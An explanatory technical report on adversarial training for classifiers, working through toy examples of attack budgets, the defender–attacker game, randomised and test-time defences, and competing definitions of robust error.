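# Adversarial training as a learning algorithm, and how its robustness is measured

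## What are the classifier, the attack and the learning algorithm?

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. At each step of training, a program alters the examples so that the model gets them wrong, then adjusts the model so that it does better on the altered versions. To measure robustness after training, testers attack the finished model and count how often they still succeed. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, partly because an image is a list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly, but people have attacked and defended spam filters, malware detectors and language models in much the same way.

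### A classifier and its mistakes

A classifier is a function M, also called the model, that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. The model is right on x when M(x) = y, where y is the correct label for x. In current work M is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters (θ), and training means choosing θ.

Nobody can follow a real network by hand, so a toy version is useful. Its inputs are pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂). It computes the score 2·x₁ − x₂ and answers + if the score is positive, − if it is negative:

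M(x) = sign(2·x₁ − x₂)

The line where the score is zero is the decision boundary. Take four labelled points:

| Point | Correct label | Score | Model's answer | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 2.0 | + | 0.13 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | + | 0.6 | + | 0.44 |
| (−0.2, 0.9) | − | −1.3 | − | 0.24 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | + | −1.5 | − (wrong) | 1.70 |

The model gets the last point wrong and the other three right. If these four points are the only possible inputs and are equally likely, the model's clean error, which is the expected share of unaltered inputs it gets wrong, is 1/4.

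The last column of the table is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·score)), with y counted as +1 or −1. It is the two-label case of cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. The logistic loss is a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that is large when the model is badly wrong and small when it is comfortably right. Training uses a surrogate because the number of mistakes, which is what people care about, usually stays the same when the parameters change very slightly, so it doesn't show which way to change them. The second point has a higher loss than the first, although the model gets both right, because its score is closer to zero.

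The gradient of a smooth loss lists how fast the loss changes as each number changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to change the model so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the model fixed and uses the gradient with respect to x to change the input so that the loss rises. At (0.5, 0.4) that gradient is about (−0.71, 0.35), so lowering x₁ or raising x₂ increases the loss, and a small change in x₁ has about twice the effect of the same change in x₂. For a neural network, backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently.

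### From a dataset to a model

Real classifiers have to handle more than four inputs. The standard assumption is that labelled examples are drawn independently from a data distribution D, which fixes how likely each pair (x, y) is. The developer sees only samples from D: a training set to learn from, and a test set held back to estimate how well the model does on inputs it has not seen. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this assumption an idealisation. Real data need not come from such a simple mechanism, but the assumption lets one distinguish performance on the sample from performance on the population.

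A learning algorithm turns a dataset into a model. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a map that takes a dataset of any size and outputs one function from a chosen family. Adversarial training is a learning algorithm in this sense. Clean error is a property of the model rather than of the algorithm. Running the same algorithm on a different dataset produces a different model, very likely with a different clean error.

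The standard case is empirical risk minimisation. "Empirical risk" just means average loss on the training set. The algorithm picks, from the family F, a model that makes this average as small as possible:

A(S) = a model M in F that minimises (1/m) · Σ loss(M, xᵢ, yᵢ)

where S is the training set and the sum runs over its m examples. The family has to be limited because, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes, no one can search through all possible functions. In the toy case F could be every classifier of the form sign(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂). The choice w = (2, −1) has an average logistic loss of about 0.63 on the four points, and empirical risk minimisation would compare that figure with the one for every other choice of w. No choice gets all four points right, as it happens. The point (1, 0) requires w₁ to be positive, (−0.5, 0.5) requires w₂ to be larger than w₁, and (−0.2, 0.9)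 requires w₂ to be less than about a fifth of w₁. The best clean error available in this family is 1/4, whatever the algorithm does.

Nobody finds the exact minimum for neural networks either. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent: take a small random batch of training examples, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ, move θ a small step in the opposite direction, and repeat. Berner and colleagues point out that on a non-convex loss, one with many separate valleys, this can settle in a valley that is not the deepest. The algorithm people run therefore includes the starting values, the step sizes and when training stops.

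This recipe has worked very well for reducing clean error, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on inputs that someone has tampered with. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that the recipe often fails on such inputs.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a real input x and has the same correct label, but that the model gets wrong. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines "close" with an attack space T, a rule that gives for each input x the set T(x) of altered inputs the attacker may use. The attacker's aim is to find the ideal attack, which is the member of T(x) with the highest loss. Finding it exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so the attacker runs a search, such as projected gradient descent, which increases the loss in small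 steps and may miss the worst input.

Most attack spaces in the literature are balls around x, with a perturbation budget ε as the radius. The shape of the ball depends on the norm, the way of measuring the size of a change:

- **ℓ∞ ball:** no single number in the input may change by more than ε. All of them may change at once.
- **ℓ2 ball:** the ordinary straight-line distance from x to x′ (square the changes, add them, take the root) may not exceed ε.

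In the plane, the ℓ∞ norm allows perturbations within a square and the ℓ2 norm allows them within a disc. Suppose the budget is 0.25 and the input is (0.5, 0.4), which the toy model correctly classifies as + with a score of 0.6. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can lower x₁ and raise x₂ by 0.25 each, reaching (0.25, 0.65). The score falls to −0.15 and the answer flips to −. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker's best move is straight toward the decision boundary, which lowers the score by 0.25·√5, or about 0.56. The score falls to 0.04 and the answer is still +. The same budget gives different results under the two norms, so a claim that a model withstands "a perturbation of 0.25" means little unless the norm is specified.

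A common attack budget for images is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the most common case for CIFAR, a family of small-image benchmarks. A digital image typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. An image in CIFAR-10, the ten-class version, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can change 3,072 numbers. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the example that Dai and colleagues use, the attacker could shift a single colour value by half its range or move every value by a little over two steps.

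*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason why 3% is enough, based on a calculation for linear models like the toy one. If the input has n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, an ℓ∞ attacker who pushes each number by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n even though no single number changes by more than ε, so thousands of changes too small to matter individually add up. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

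Papers disagree about whether people can see a change of 8/255, although the limit is popular. Based on sample images of scanned ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes changes up to 8/255 as imperceptible and changes from 16/255 as noticeable. In the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed changes of 8/255 often enough that the paper questions whether such images count as successful attacks. Trials with people are better evidence, but the two papers also used different images. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible because an ℓ∞ bound alone does not determine how distorted an image looks. It seems safest to treat 8/255 as a convention that makes results comparable. Other fields use different values, and *Useful nonrobust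 features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 as its main setting.

An attack space need not be a ball. Dai and colleagues list colour shifts, small spatial distortions and simulated weather as alternatives. For malware, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that the natural constraint is that the altered program must still do its damage. Measuring the distance between the original and altered files would tell us little about whether it does.

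### When the attack happens, and what the attacker knows

This report is about test-time attacks, also known as evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a model that has already been trained. In poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training data, or sometimes the model itself, before or during training, so the target is the learning algorithm. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates the two by the stage of learning at which the attacker acts. A defence against one need not help against the other. For example, Zhao remarks that adversarial training may make a model more robust around each test input and still leave a backdoor in the training set undetected.

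The definition of an attack must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the defence, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because they want to test the worst case. NIST's definition explicitly includes attackers who adapt to the defence in place. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs. NIST places a range of grey-box attackers between the two, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

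Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels, and can guess roughly what kind of pictures the developer trained it on. That is enough to train a substitute model, attack the substitute with full white-box access, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) built adversarial examples against one small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A smaller network that made no mistakes on the original images misclassified 20.3% of the altered ones.

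### Where adversarial examples came from

That 2013 paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that image networks have them. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and for every sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise was much less harmful. On one of their digit networks, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently developed gradient-based attacks, with security applications in mind, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first came out in 2013. People had been tricking linear spam filters with a few well-chosen words since 2004, and Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that computer-vision researchers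 date the field from the deep-network results.

Researchers began training on the attacks almost immediately. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually refreshed it and mixed it into the training set. Their digit network reached a clean test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for a network of that size using the best conventional technique they cited. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, not robustness. Searching for each adversarial example was also too slow for large-scale training.

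Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical by replacing the search with a single gradient step. They allowed each pixel in an image of a digit to change by up to 0.25, which is huge by the standards of colour photographs but leaves the digits readable. Their type of network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error stayed between 86% and 91%, so it mattered that the training examples were chosen to cause errors. However, the 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack used in training, and a better search could find failures that this attack misses. The true robust error counts every input that some allowed change can make the network misclassify, so it is at least 17.9%.

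## How are training and testing written as one composition?

The 17.9% error that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on digits depended on both how they trained the network and which attack they then ran against it. Dai and colleagues separate these choices by describing robustness as a game between a defender, who builds a model, and an attacker, who tries to make it fail. They call this single attack robustness because both players work with one attack space T.

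### The single-attack game

The game has five steps:

1. The defender picks a defence algorithm A, the whole recipe from training data to deployed model. The defender knows T and may design A around it.
2. The attacker picks an attack procedure P̃, an algorithm that takes an input x, its correct label y and a model, and returns an altered input from T(x). The attacker may use knowledge of A to make this choice.
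3. The defender runs A on the training set and gets a model M.
4. For each test example (x, y), the defender runs M on the altered input P̃(x, y, M) and compares the answer with y.
5. The defender wins if, with high probability, M's error on the altered inputs is at most δ_r and its error on unaltered inputs is at most δ_c.

The thresholds δ_r and δ_c are the highest error rates acceptable for the task. "With high probability" allows for randomness, for instance in the training run. If T(x) includes x itself, as every ball centered at x does, the error under the strongest attacker is at least as high as the clean error, so δ_c matters against that attacker only if it is lower than δ_r.

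Step 5 counts errors on whatever P̃ returns, and P̃ may fall well short of the ideal attack:

P(x, y, M) = an x′ in T(x) that makes ℓ(M(x′), y) as large as possible

where ℓ is the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The toy classifier sign(2·x₁ − x₂) shows how much the difference can matter. Take its four equally likely points, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, and thresholds δ_r = 0.4 and δ_c = 0.3. The ideal attack can shift any score by 0.75. That is enough to flip the answer at (0.5, 0.4), and the model gets (−0.5, 0.5) wrong anyway, so the error under attack is 1/2 and the defender loses.

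If the attacker instead tries ten random points in the square around each input, it keeps one that the model misclassifies, if any. Only 2.25% of the square around (0.5, 0.4) lies across the decision boundary, so ten tries succeed about one time in five. The expected error under attack is about 0.30, and the defender wins with the same model.

So a win in this game is a win against one procedure. For a win to establish a fact about the model, the defender must beat every procedure, which means replacing P̃ with P in step 5. Dai and colleagues do use P later in the paper, when they define error over several attack spaces, but in practice people have to play the game with P̃.

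### Earlier versions of the game

Dai and colleagues adapted their game from Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), whose *Adversarial Machine Learning* covers poisoning as well as test-time attacks. In the 2011 game, the defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker picks one procedure to contaminate the training data and another to contaminate the evaluation data. The defender then learns a model from the contaminated training set, and the last step compares the model's predictions on the contaminated evaluation set with the correct labels. The two papers' notation is easy to confuse, because A with the superscript "train" is the attacker's poisoning in the 2011 paper, while A_train is the defender's training in Dai and colleagues' paper.

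Without the poisoning, the 2011 game is close to the first four steps above. Its definition has no attack space and no thresholds to decide who wins or loses.

The idea is older than the 2011 paper. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) studied "prediction games" between a learner who produces a model and an adversary who may change the distribution of the model's inputs. In *The security of machine learning*, which shares three authors with the 2011 paper, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) wrote out separate games for test-time attacks and for poisoning.

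Some of these early games give the attacker goals other than hurting the defender as much as possible. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) point out that a fraudster wants profit, which isn't the exact opposite of what an email provider wants from a spam filter. They warn that planning for the most damaging attacker can be too pessimistic. The single-attack game assumes that attacker because it is designed to show how badly a model can fail. It is much less informative about how often real attackers will try to make the model fail.

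### The two halves of a defence

In an appendix, Dai and colleagues split the defence algorithm into a training procedure and a test procedure:

A = A_test ∘ A_train

The circle means that the map on the right acts first. If H is the set of possible models, the two maps have these types:

- **A_train: datasets → H.** It takes the training set and returns a model.
- **A_test: H → H.** It takes that model and returns the model that the defender deploys.

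For a training set S, the deployed model is M = A_test(A_train(S)). The map A_test covers anything the defence does to handle inputs after training has ended. Its name is slightly misleading, because it does not involve scoring a model on a test set.

Adversarial training takes place entirely in A_train. Dai and colleagues give the example of training on attacks found by projected gradient descent in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. A_test is the identity, so it returns the model it received.

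Their other example is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to each input at test time. Here A_train is ordinary training, except that the training examples also carry Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve). A_test wraps the trained model in a function that adds fresh noise z before every prediction:

A_test(M)(x) = M(x + z)

This is simpler than the method it stands for. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier by a vote over all possible noise:

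A_test(M)(x) = the label that M(x + z) is most likely to return

The two wrappers behave differently. In the toy model, the correct answer at (0.5, 0.4) is +. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each coordinate, the single noisy call returns + there about 86% of the time, and the vote always returns +. If the attacker moves the input to (0.25, 0.65), the worst corner of the ℓ∞ square, the single call still returns + about 39% of the time, while the vote always returns −. The vote does no better than the unwrapped model here, as expected, because Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier leaves its answers unchanged. The vote can help with other models, and their certificates depend on it.

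The vote is also a model in the ordinary sense, because it assigns one label to each input, whereas the single noisy call can give two answers to the same input. In practice, even the vote is not fully deterministic. Nobody can compute its probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the deployed program estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies and may occasionally return a different label. Whether the example uses the single noisy call or the deployed vote, H has to include random functions for the paper's formula to cover it.

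### The attack in training and the attack in evaluation

Adversarial training includes an attack procedure that runs inside A_train, against the partially trained model, on training examples. The attacker's P̃ is a separate procedure that runs in step 4, against the finished model, on test examples. Both procedures must stay inside T, but they are, and should be, otherwise independent.

If the evaluation had to reuse the training attack, the defender would choose its attack, because the training attack is part of A. The defender could then pick a procedure that returns every input unchanged, and the error under attack would equal the clean error. A weak attack, such as the single gradient step behind the 17.9% figure, causes a milder version of the same problem. In the game, the attacker chooses P̃ after the defender has chosen A, so the attacker can look at the attack inside A_train and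 pick a better one.

A_train can also contain no attack. Randomised smoothing, for example, trains on random noise, which does not depend on the model's errors. One can still evaluate the resulting model with any P̃ and compare it fairly with an adversarially trained model.

### Does the attacker move before or after training?

The attacker commits to P̃ in step 2, before the model exists, but P̃ takes the model as one of its inputs. The attacker therefore fixes a plan in advance, such as "compute the gradient of the given model and follow it uphill". The plan runs in step 4 with access to M, so the attack is still white-box.

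Barreno and colleagues make the timing more explicit. In their game for test-time attacks, the attacker first picks a procedure A_E. The evaluation draws a training set X, trains the model f on it, and then computes A_E(X, f), so the attacker can use the training data as well as the model.

In principle, the attacker loses nothing by committing early. Any way of choosing an attack after looking at M is a function of M, so the attacker could have named that function in step 2. P̃ could even be "give M to a team of researchers for a month and run whatever they come up with". An evaluator may run a standard attack without looking at the model, but this uses far less freedom than the rules allow. The same notation covers black-box attackers, whose P̃ may only query M.

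In effect, the defender moves first and the attacker replies, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. Brückner and colleagues consider this kind of game appropriate when the attacker has full information about the model. They think that assumption is usually pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish their security measures in full. In the games they study, both players move at once.

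The order can affect the outcome. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for changing inputs. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of non-random choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. With the penalty, the attacker moves only inputs that are close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This leaves a strip on the + side with no genuine + inputs, so the defender's best reply is to relabel the strip −. Relabeling moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. The proof depends on the penalty. Without it, they show that a trivial equilibrium can exist, in which the attacker pushes every input toward the boundary and the defender can do nothing about it.

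### Randomness in training and in prediction

Training uses random numbers for the network's starting values, the order of the batches and often the starting points of the inner attacks. Training is then A_train(S, r), where r stands for all of these numbers. r is fixed before the attacker runs P̃, and a white-box attacker sees the trained model. Randomness in prediction is different because the defender draws it after the attacker has chosen x′.

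Write M_z for a model that uses the random draw z when it answers. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) define its error under the ideal attack in a way that comes to this:

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in T(x) of [ probability over z that M_z(x′) ≠ y ] ]

The maximum is taken outside the probability because the attacker must choose one x′ without knowing z. Each example now contributes a probability instead of a 0 or a 1.

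Their small example has inputs on a line. Half of the data is at 0 with label −, a quarter is at −1 with label +, and a quarter is at 1 with label +. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. One answers + only to the left of −1/2, and the other answers + only to the right of 1/2. Each has a clean error of 1/4 because it misses one group of + points. Under attack, each has an error of 1 because the attacker moves the + points to 0, where both classifiers answer −, and moves the − points to whichever side the classifier labels +.

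Now the defender tosses a fair coin for each prediction to decide which classifier answers. The attack still succeeds on every + point. On a − point, the attacker must guess a side and is right half the time, so the error falls to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A classifier that always answered − would have an error of only 1/2, but the example is meant to show the effect of the coin. If the attacker could see the coin before moving the input, the maximum would go inside the probability and the error would return to 1. A white-box claim about a randomised defence should therefore specify who sees the random draw, and when.

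In theory, if both players may randomise, the error also doesn't depend on who moves first. Meunier and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on the loss, that the lowest error the defender can guarantee by moving first (or get arbitrarily close to) then equals the highest error the attacker can guarantee by moving first.

### Which defences do not fit?

Dai and colleagues write that their formulation "models all existing defenses", on the grounds that every defence acts during training, at test time or both. The premise is fine, but it doesn't imply that the test-time part always has the type H → H.

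That type does cover more than one might think. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, sort such defences into those that clean up the input before the model sees it and those that adjust the model to the input. In the usual case both fit:

- **Cleaning the input:** A_test(M)(x) = M(clean(x))
- **Adjusting the model:** A_test(M)(x) = M_x(x), where M_x is M after the adjustment to x

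The answer depends only on x and any random draw, however much computation it takes. A defence that looks things up in its training data also fits the type if we count the stored data as part of the model. The type doesn't fit when the answer to x depends on other inputs.

A wrapper for the toy model could subtract the batch's average score before taking the sign. The point (0.5, 0.4) has a score of 0.6. In a batch with (1, 0), whose score is 2, the average is 1.3, so the wrapper labels the point −. In a batch with (−0.2, 0.9), whose score is −1.3, the average is −0.35, so it labels the point +. Because the point's label depends on the rest of the batch, the wrapper is not a function from single inputs to labels.

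Real defences have the same property. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) analyse several in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. One, called DENT, adjusts a few of the network's parameters on each incoming batch to make its predictions more confident, then restores the original network before the next batch. Another, runtime masking and cleansing, takes one input at a time. It finds the most similar examples in a stored set of adversarial examples, updates the model on them, and keeps the updated model for the next input, so an answer can depend on every earlier input.

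A third defence, from Goldwasser and coauthors, may refuse to answer. It uses the test batch to learn a set of inputs that it will label, and returns the symbol ⊥ for everything else. Adding ⊥ to the list of labels is easy, but step 5 then needs a new way of scoring. If a refusal counts as a mistake, refusing an attacked input doesn't improve the defence's score, but if it doesn't count, a defender can refuse everything and never be wrong. Chen and colleagues follow Goldwasser and coauthors in reporting two rates, both of which a defender has to keep low: the share of attacked inputs that get a wrong answer, and the share of clean inputs that get a refusal. Barreno and colleagues had earlier faced the same problem with SpamBayes, a spam filter that can label a message "unsure". They kept their analysis to two labels, partly because the user sees the unsure messages along with the good ones.

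A wider type for the deployed model covers all of these cases. Let b be the batch size, Q the set of possible memories and Z the set of possible random draws:

A_test(M): Q × Xᵇ × Z → Q × (Y ∪ {⊥})ᵇ

The deployed defence takes its current memory, a batch of inputs and a random draw. It returns an updated memory and either a label or a refusal for each input. Dai and colleagues' version is the special case with one input per batch, no memory and no refusals.

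The attack procedure P̃ also has to work on batches now. It takes a batch of labelled examples and returns an altered one, with each x′ in the T(x) of its original x. P̃ can no longer take the finished model as an input, because the defence doesn't produce that model until it receives the altered batch. Chen and colleagues give the attacker the trained base model, the training data and full knowledge of the test procedure, but not the random numbers that procedure will draw. The attacker then looks for a batch that will fool the model the defence produces from it. This is harder than attacking a fixed model, since each change to the batch also changes the model.

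Several other rules must be stated that were unnecessary in the single-attack game. Chen and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see the defence's memory from those who can't. They also distinguish attackers who must pass batches along in their natural order from those who can collect many inputs and send them in the worst order. This reordering was enough to break DENT completely. Croce and colleagues also ask whether the attacker controls one image in the batch or all of them.

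*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a paper in theoretical computer science, defines a game with a similar split. The defender publishes a classifier with clean error at most ε (an error rate here, not a perturbation budget), the attacker replies with a batch of inputs, and the defender accepts or flags the whole batch. The defender must accept natural batches. For any other batch, either the classifier's error is at most 7ε or the defender must flag it. The game sets no attack space, so the attacker may send anything that can pass for natural data.

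*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) lets the defender keep computing after the attacker's batch arrives. The defence is a pair, B_Train and B_Inference. B_Train publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps a string hidden from the attacker. B_Inference uses that string and the batch to produce the final answers and flags.

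They then prove that the extra phase can matter. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender with a training budget of about S, who uses roughly √S more after seeing the batch, withstands attackers with a budget of about S. On the same task, no defender with that training budget can publish a fixed model that is robust, even to weaker attackers, if the model must run on a budget much smaller than √S. The task was built for the proof and allows many valid answers to an input, so the theorem doesn't show that any existing test-time defence for images works. If the published model may be large enough to contain B_Inference, the defender can publish B_Inference as the model, which turns the two-phase defence into an ordinary one. A limit on the model's size can rule this out, and the composition then loses generality.

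## What exactly is robust error?

The single-attack game ends by comparing the model's error under attack with a threshold. If the attacker always finds the ideal attack, that error is the model's robust error:

R(M) = E over (x, y) from D of [ max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y) ]

The loss ℓ(M(x′), y) is 1 if the model's answer on the altered input x′ differs from y, the correct label of the original x, and 0 if it matches. The maximum over T(x) is 1 if at least one allowed alteration makes the model wrong. E is the expected value over labelled examples drawn from the data distribution D. So R(M) is the probability that a randomly drawn example has some allowed alteration that the model gets wrong. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the same quantity adversarial risk and allows any loss in place of ℓ.

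No attack procedure appears in the formula, so a harmful alteration counts even if no known search would find it.

### Why does the maximum sit inside the expectation?

The attacker sees each input before altering it and can alter each one differently. If the maximum were outside the average, the attacker would have to choose one alteration and apply it to all inputs. For the toy classifier sign(2·x₁ − x₂) with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker who alters each of the four points separately can make the model misclassify three of them. An attacker who must add the same shift to all four can make it misclassify at most two, because lowering the scores moves the + points toward misclassification and the − point away from it.

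The maximum can go outside the expectation if the attacker chooses a whole data distribution rather than a shift. Meunier and colleagues prove that if this attacker moves no input by more than ε and keeps each input's label, it has exactly the same power against a fixed model as an attacker who moves each input separately.

Two other measures come from changing one of the two operations:

- **A maximum over examples instead of an expectation.** Uesato and colleagues' name for this is worst-case risk. With a 0–1 loss it is 1 as soon as the model gets a single possible input wrong, so the toy model scores 1 before anyone attacks it.
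- **An average over alterations instead of a maximum.** Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, propose this for settings with noise but no attacker, such as scans from imperfect hospital equipment. With uniform noise of up to 0.3 in each coordinate, the toy model's average error is about 0.27. Its robust error at the same budget is 0.5.

Wang and colleagues argue that a network that withstands 95% of random noise overall could be a better choice than one that withstands every alteration on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the rest. That seems right if the noise is random, but performance under random noise would be a poor guide if someone were searching for the 5% that makes the first network fail.

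### Robust error is at least clean error

If T(x) contains x itself, the maximum loss over T(x) is at least ℓ(M(x), y), the loss with no alteration. Taking the expectation of both sides gives R(M) ≥ clean error. Without this condition, the inequality can fail. If the attack space contains only foggy versions of each photograph, a model trained on foggy photographs could do better on the altered inputs than on the originals.

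The difference between the two errors is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that the attacker can push across the decision boundary:

R(M) = clean error + share of inputs that are right but vulnerable

*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) starts from an earlier result that, for two classes, the last term equals ε times a "nonlocal total variation". As ε shrinks, this total variation approaches the length of the decision boundary, weighted by how much data lies near it. A classifier with low robust error therefore needs to make few mistakes and have a boundary that avoids regions dense with data.

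### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier we can compute the ideal attack exactly. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the score and count y as +1 or −1. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the classifier is right. If the attacker adds a change δ to the input, the margin becomes

y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + Σ y·wᵢ·δᵢ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε, whatever the others are. The attacker can therefore minimise the sum one term at a time. The lowest value of y·wᵢ·δᵢ is −ε·|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by choosing δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the terms gives the worst-case margin:

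min over δ of y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive the general version, in which ‖w‖₁ gives way to the dual of whichever norm limits the attacker. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm itself, which is where the factor √5 for the toy model came from.

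The toy model has w = (2, −1), so ‖w‖₁ = 3, and a budget of 0.3 lowers every margin by 0.9:

| Point | Correct label | Margin | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | + | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| (−0.2, 0.9) | − | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | + | −1.5 | −2.4 |

Two worst-case margins are negative, so the robust error is 2/4, as it was at a budget of 0.25.

### Robust accuracy as the budget grows

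Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Since a larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same input, robust accuracy never rises as ε grows. In the linear case, a correctly classified point fails once ε reaches its margin divided by ‖w‖₁, which is its ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary. For the first three points these distances are 0.67, 0.2 and 0.43. The toy model's robust accuracy is therefore 3/4 for ε below 0.2, then 1/2 until 0.43, then 1/4 until 0.67, and 0 after that.

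A single figure, such as 50% at a budget of 0.3, is one point on this curve. Two models can have the same robust accuracy at that budget but very different curves, and the accuracy of one may fall sharply at a slightly larger budget. The area under the curve is another summary. It equals the average distance an input must move before the model gets it wrong, counting inputs that are already wrong as 0. For the toy model this is (0.67 + 0.2 + 0.43 + 0)/4, or about 0.33. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses "robustness" only for an average distance of this kind and "risk" for the error rate at a fixed budget.

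### Which label should the answer match?

The formula compares M(x′) with the label of the original input. That is a choice, and Diochnos and colleagues found three different choices in the literature. An altered input x′ counts as a successful attack if:

- **Corrupted instance:** M(x′) differs from the correct label of x.
- **Prediction change:** M(x′) differs from M(x), the model's own answer on the original.
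- **Error region:** M(x′) differs from the correct label of x′.

To apply the third definition to the toy example we need a correct label for every point in the plane, not just the four. Suppose the true rule is − when x₂ is above 0.75 and + otherwise, which agrees with all four labels. With the budget still at 0.3, the definitions give three different answers:

| Point | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
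|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | safe | safe | safe |
| (0.5, 0.4) | fails | fails | fails |
| (−0.2, 0.9) | safe | safe | fails |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | fails | safe | fails |
| **Robust error** | 2/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The model wrongly classifies (−0.5, 0.5) as − by a wide margin. Its score there is −1.5 and the attacker can move the score by only 0.9, so the answer stays − and the point is robust under the prediction-change definition. If the budget were 0.6, the attacker could move the point to where the model correctly answers +, which would be a successful attack under the same definition.

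The point (−0.2, 0.9) shows the opposite problem. The attacker can lower x₂ to 0.6, where the true label is + but the model still predicts −. Under the corrupted-instance definition, that prediction counts as correct because it matches the original label, even though it is wrong for the input the model received.

Two conditions determine when the definitions agree. If the model is right on every original input, M(x) is the correct label of x, so corrupted instance and prediction change are equivalent. If no allowed alteration changes the correct label, a condition Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, corrupted instance and error region are equivalent. If both conditions hold, all three definitions are equivalent.

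Without them the differences can be large. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are random strings of bits. The true rule outputs "yes" if certain bits are all 1, and the learned model has the same form but may use the wrong bits. Suppose the true rule uses two bits, the model uses those two plus eight unnecessary ones, and the attacker can flip up to three bits. The paper's formulas give a robust error of 17% under prediction change, 33% under corrupted instance and 100% under error region. The last figure is 100% because, from any string, the attacker can make the true output "yes" with at most two flips and, if needed, use one more to set an unnecessary bit to 0, which makes the model output "no".

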